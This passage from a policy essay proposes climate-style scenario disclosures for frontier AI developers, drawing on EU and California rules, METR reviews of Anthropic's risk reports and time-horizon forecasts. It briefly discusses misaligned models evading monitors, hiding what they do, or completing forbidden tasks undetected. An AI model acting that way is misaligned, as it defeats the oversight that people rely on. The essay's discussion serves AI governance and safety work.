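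| Company-wide document | A safety and security framework, reassessed every year | A public framework, reviewed every year | A public framework, much like California's |
| Document for each model | A model report, sent to the EU's AI Office | A public transparency report | Largely follows California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |

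The EU's model report is the most detailed of these documents. In it, a developer describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. The report goes to regulators, and the public gets at most a summary. California's transparency report is public. In it, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

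California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. These rules give the documents more force than most voluntary climate reports have, but they also give lawyers a reason to write vague promises that are hard to break, such as a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

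No law in the table requires a developer to report how AI risk affects its finances or how its strategy would fare in different futures. The European code comes closest, because it requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. OpenAI describes its Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework it wrote for the EU, but the summary leaves out any such estimates OpenAI has made.

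#### Internal use

Developers often use a model internally for weeks before releasing it, and some of the most serious risks arise then because the model may help build its successor. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. OpenAI's Governance Framework covers internal use only when a model might get around human oversight.

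In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a guide to writing a single internal-use report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. It covers AI systems that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them. For each threat, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. With an AI system, means are its capabilities, motive is the evidence about its alignment, and opportunity depends on its access and on who is monitoring it.

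This structure suits AI risk better than the four pillars do because it follows the way a harm would happen. A developer that reports alarming capabilities and weak evidence of alignment has to show that it limits the model's opportunity to cause harm, and a reader can see at once if it does not. Under the TCFD's headings, the same facts could be scattered across several sections.

### What outside assessors found

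The French non-profit SaferAI published the fullest scoring of developers' frameworks in December 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, specified the capability level at which it would pause development, or looked systematically for risks nobody had yet identified.

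These scores are much less favorable than the mapping, in which Anthropic meets more than half of the items. Part of the difference may be real improvement, since Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its Governance Framework after the scoring. But much of it probably comes from the different criteria. A company can satisfy the TCFD item by fully describing how it manages risk, but SaferAI's criteria require it to state how much risk it accepts.

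Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It did not think the report had established the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

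METR reviewed the August report's treatment of misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

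The October review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism on that occasion, although a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may still write more cautiously.

In November METR followed up with a deeper study of automated research, for which it saw extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,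 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

### Whether the four headings would have exposed the faults

Organizing the disclosures under the TCFD's four pillars would not have brought out some of the information behind METR's findings. Anthropic could have reported the same survey result, with the same miscounted answer, under metrics. It could also have given the same account of its monitoring under risk management, and that account looked worse only to people who had seen the missing examples. The TCFD also says that disclosures should be verifiable, but this would have helped only if someone had verified them.

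The headings would have been more useful for the gaps in reasoning if Anthropic had answered the resilience item properly. That would have meant considering how its safety case would hold up if its next models were much better at hiding what they do. Readers could then have seen how much the case depended on limited capabilities, which was METR's main point in October. A scenario in which AI doubles the speed of research without replacing the researchers would likewise have filled the gap that METR found in the February report. But companies leave out the resilience item, or answer it vaguely, more often than any other.

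The threshold is a harder case. One of the TCFD's principles is that disclosures should be consistent from year to year, and a company that followed it closely might have shown its results under both the old and new definitions. Anthropic told readers in its policy and in the risk report that the definition had changed, but they still lacked the evidence to judge which side of the threshold the models fell on.

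Supporters of the format can fairly reply that it was never meant to replace an expert review. Its headings also cover matters outside the scope of METR's reviews, such as the safety budget. A company could have an excellent argument about its current models while cutting the team that will have to write the argument for its next ones.

When OpenAI accepts the risk from a model, it already records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification might stop holding. For a safety case that depends on monitoring, one condition might be a test in which a model completes a forbidden task without the monitors detecting it. Such a list could connect the two kinds of report. If a developer published it, readers could learn that the argument was out of date without waiting for the next report.

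## Reporting uncertain AI progress as scenarios

In a resilience disclosure, a frontier developer would explain whether its safeguards will be ready if AI improves faster than it expects, and what it will do if they are not. Most companies leave the resilience disclosure out of their climate reports, and the Partnership on AI's draft omits it too. But much of the information needed for one already exists. METR measures how quickly AI abilities grow, several organisations have published scenarios, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier. In the invented example below, a safeguard due in 15 months is ready in time if progress returns to its older pace, but about six months late if the current pace continues.

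### Measuring how fast AI improves

METR introduced the *time horizon* in March 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time a person needs to complete it. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50 percent.

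The time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can manage, doubled about every seven months from 2019 until early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

People often misread these figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model works on its own. It also doesn't mean that the model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

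The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR can check. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR also had the models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

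The gap between tests and everyday work may be much larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. These ratios are rough, because internal work is messier than a test and some of it may be impossible for anyone. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between types of work.

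The research group Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is useful for comparing models and noticing changes in the pace of progress. However, the score has no everyday unit, so a threshold stated in index points would mean little to most readers. Epoch AI has found faster progress on three measures of ability, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

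### Published scenarios

Governments and researchers have already described scenarios for AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, sets out four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The OECD says the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. They also differ in how controllable AI is, how widely people use it, what happens to jobs and how well countries cooperate. *The future of AI*, from the think tank CFG, also has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion.

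These sets could serve as reference scenarios, but they are meant for policymakers planning for a whole society. A developer would still have to work out what "continued" progress means for its own models and safeguards, just as a cement maker has to turn a global climate scenario into local demand for cement.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, publishes dates and probabilities for AI milestones. One is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these forecasts in August, assuming developers go as fast as they technically can.

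| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work together, share a model and have seen much the same evidence. They roughly agree on the earliest date the milestone could arrive, but the latest dates they take seriously are 40 years apart. Their disagreement is an example of deep uncertainty and suggests that a developer should not plan around any one forecaster's median.

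### How past forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in 2025 and included many checkable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on a standard coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction.

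They were grading their own work, though they were fairly open about its faults. Their original graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but it was almost exactly on schedule compared with a typical run of the model behind the graph. Readers could not have discovered this from the graph alone, which is a good reason to publish the numbers behind a scenario.

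Other forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

In 2026 the larger surprises came from fast progress. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown by November, though the forecast extends through 2027.

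METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, that outcome had a probability below 4 percent under their most aggressive model. METR's estimate could be wrong, but a developer that had planned only for the central forecast would have had little time to adjust.

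### What developers already say about the future

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has met its goal of an automated research intern and is making strong progress towards the full AI researcher it wants by March 2028. OpenAI also says it cannot assume safety work will keep pace, and promises to slow or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. The paper gives a target date for the AI researcher but no date by which the necessary safeguards should be ready. Anthropic's roadmap has dates for some safeguards, but it does not show how the plan would change if progress were faster or slower.

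The EU's Code of Practice goes further by asking developers to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on joint forecasts with other developers. Developers must justify the estimate and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 4.1 makes the estimate more meaningful by requiring that a developer's tiers be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

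In the same framework, the developer describes which safeguards each tier would require. For each model, it also outlines for the EU's AI Office how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it plans. The Code does not explicitly require the developer to say whether the safeguards for the next tier will be ready by the estimated date. It also lets the developer remove sensitive commercial information from its published summary, so the public may never see the estimate.

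### An invented example

Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 27 hours. The company has set a capability threshold at 160 hours, or four working weeks, and its policy requires a new monitoring system for any model above it. The system will take 15 months to build.

The horizon has to grow by a factor of 5.9 (160 ÷ 27), or 2.57 doublings. Multiplying 2.57 by the doubling time gives the time until the model reaches the threshold.

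| Scenario | Doubling time | Threshold reached after | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current pace continues | 3.6 months | 9 months | 6 months late |
| Progress returns to its older pace | 7 months | 18 months | 3 months early |
| Progress slows sharply | 12 months | 31 months | 16 months early |

The safeguard is ready in two of the three scenarios, but that count is misleading because the scenarios are not equally likely. The break-even doubling time is more useful. It is 5.8 months (15 months divided by 2.57 doublings), and the safeguard will be late if the doubling time is any shorter. If the current pace lasts, the company would miss its own deadline.

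Other assumptions matter as much as the pace. The next table gives the number of months until the model reaches the threshold when each assumption is changed on its own. The safeguard is late wherever the figure is below 15.

| Changed assumption | 3.6-month doubling | 7-month doubling | 12-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 18 | 31 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times longer | 5 | 10 | 16 |
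| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 14 | 26 | 45 |
| The horizon is 33 times shorter, as in OpenAI's everyday work | 27 | 53 | 91 |
| Danger begins at 80 hours instead of 160 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| Unreleased models are 3 months ahead | 6 | 15 | 28 |

At the current pace, an error of 2.3 in either direction leaves the safeguard late. The safeguard is ready in every scenario only if horizons in everyday work are the right measure. Naam's ratio is for 80 percent success, so applying it to a 50 percent horizon is a simplification. For a threshold about hacking, METR's figure may be more accurate, because an attacker can usually check whether an attack worked and try again if it failed.

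The threshold is a judgement, which a developer could revise in either direction as new models appear. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one after seeing an impressive new model.

It also needs a way to tell when a model has passed the threshold. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 160 hours would require 16,000 hours of skilled work. A developer that intends to rely on evidence that takes less work to gather should say so in advance.

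### What the company would publish

Suppose the developer writes its report at the start of December 2026 and expects to lose $400 million in revenue for each month it holds back a new model. Its disclosure might cover the four things the TCFD suggested reporting about a scenario analysis as follows.

- **Scenarios.** The company considered futures in which its time horizon doubles every 3.6, 7 or 12 months. The first continues the current trend, the second returns to the trend of 2019 to early 2025, and the third assumes that growth in computing power slows. The company has not assigned probabilities to them.
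- **Assumptions and sensitivities.** The current horizon is 27 hours, the threshold is 160 hours and the monitoring system will take 15 months. The system will be late if the doubling time is shorter than 5.8 months. If the current horizon is really 2.3 times longer, the system will be late in the first two scenarios.
- **Time frames.** The model reaches the threshold in September 2027, June 2028 or mid-2029. The monitoring system should pass its first full test in September 2027 and enter service in March 2028. If the horizon reaches 54 hours before June 2027, the company will publish a revised analysis within 30 days.
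- **Resilience.** In the two slower scenarios, the company can release its models on schedule. In the fastest, it will neither release nor internally use a model above the threshold for about six months, which would cost $2.4 billion in revenue. It could finish the monitoring system by September 2027 for an extra $600 million, but has decided not to.

The 54-hour figure is a signpost. It is double 27 hours, so if models reach it in less than 5.8 months, they are improving too fast for the safeguard to be ready in time.

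The last sentence of the disclosure is the most informative. Spending $600 million to avoid a $2.4 billion loss makes financial sense if the fastest scenario has at least a 25 percent chance of happening. By refusing to spend the money, the company suggests that it either thinks the current pace is unlikely to last or would not really hold the model back. Investors and safety researchers could ask which. The calculation includes only the company's revenue, so counting harm to other people would strengthen the case for spending.

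This part works only if the company has committed to wait for the safeguard. A developer without that commitment would lose no revenue in any scenario, so it could report that its strategy is resilient while the public bore the risk of six months without the safeguard. The disclosure should therefore describe the danger during any gap as well as the financial cost.

### Objections

#### There is no counterpart to the 2°C scenario

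Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that stay the same size across the scale, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another. Time horizons have this problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doublings between 27 and 160 hours might also be harder or easier than earlier ones.

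The reply is that companies need a common assumption more than a perfect unit. Regulators could publish three doubling times and have every developer test its plans against them, much as New Zealand and Australia fix the temperatures in climate scenarios. Readers could then compare how late each developer's safeguards would be, which answers the objection about comparability. The shared doubling times would not establish how dangerous a model with a 160-hour time horizon is, and they would lack the political authority that the Paris Agreement gave to the 2°C scenario.

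#### Developers help to cause the trajectory

A frontier developer's decisions affect how fast AI improves, and its models increasingly help to build their successors. It therefore can't treat a scenario for AI progress as an outside event, as a cement maker can treat a climate scenario because it has almost no influence on the world's temperature. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Experts disagree about how far progress could speed up. Toner, Beers and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, describe some observers who expect rapid acceleration and others who regard AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

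A developer could therefore present its own plans as inevitable by telling readers that the fast scenario will happen whatever it does. To prevent this, it could publish each scenario twice, once at its planned pace and once with a deliberate slowdown. It would also have to say how it would use the computing power freed by the slowdown. In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and the computing power assigned to training models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. Delaying one model may do little to slow a company's research, so a scenario has to cover all of that research to avoid misleading readers.

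#### Trends miss sudden jumps

All three scenarios assume steady growth, but a new training method could produce a model well above the trend. In the seven-month scenario, the safeguard is ready three months before it is needed. If the horizon jumped by just a third today, from 27 to 36 hours, that margin would disappear.

To account for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a company can include one among its scenarios, or report the smallest jump that would take a model past the threshold before the safeguard is ready. The second option is better because it shows how much slack the plan has without requiring the company to guess the size of the jump. Neither option predicts when a jump will happen, so the company still needs a rule for what to do if a model finishes training above the threshold.

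#### The information is commercially sensitive

A developer may not want competitors to know how far ahead its unreleased models are, or criminals to know when a safeguard will be missing. OpenAI says it has to balance openness about its research progress with security and protecting proprietary information. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's study of automated research.

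However, the invented disclosure contains no training methods and no results from unreleased models. Its horizon and current doubling time could come from METR's public measurements. The main secrets are the safeguard's date, which the company could give to the nearest quarter, and the internal models' lead, which an auditor could confirm. The company could also follow METR's approach to redaction. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the missing evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to trust METR, but they knew on which points.

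#### A yearly report is too slow

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a 27-hour horizon in one annual report would be followed by one with a 270-hour horizon in the next. The horizon would have crossed the threshold about three months before the second report appeared. Forecasts also change quickly. Between the start of 2026 and August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to November 2027.

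This is a strong objection to copying the TCFD's timetable, but scenario analysis can follow a different one. A developer could redo the full exercise once a year and update the dates whenever a model passes a signpost. The EU's Code already has developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Even at the current pace, the horizon would reach only about 86 hours in six months, so a six-month update would come before the threshold. Outsiders could also check the signpost, because METR would probably report a 54-hour horizon in a public model even if the developer did not.
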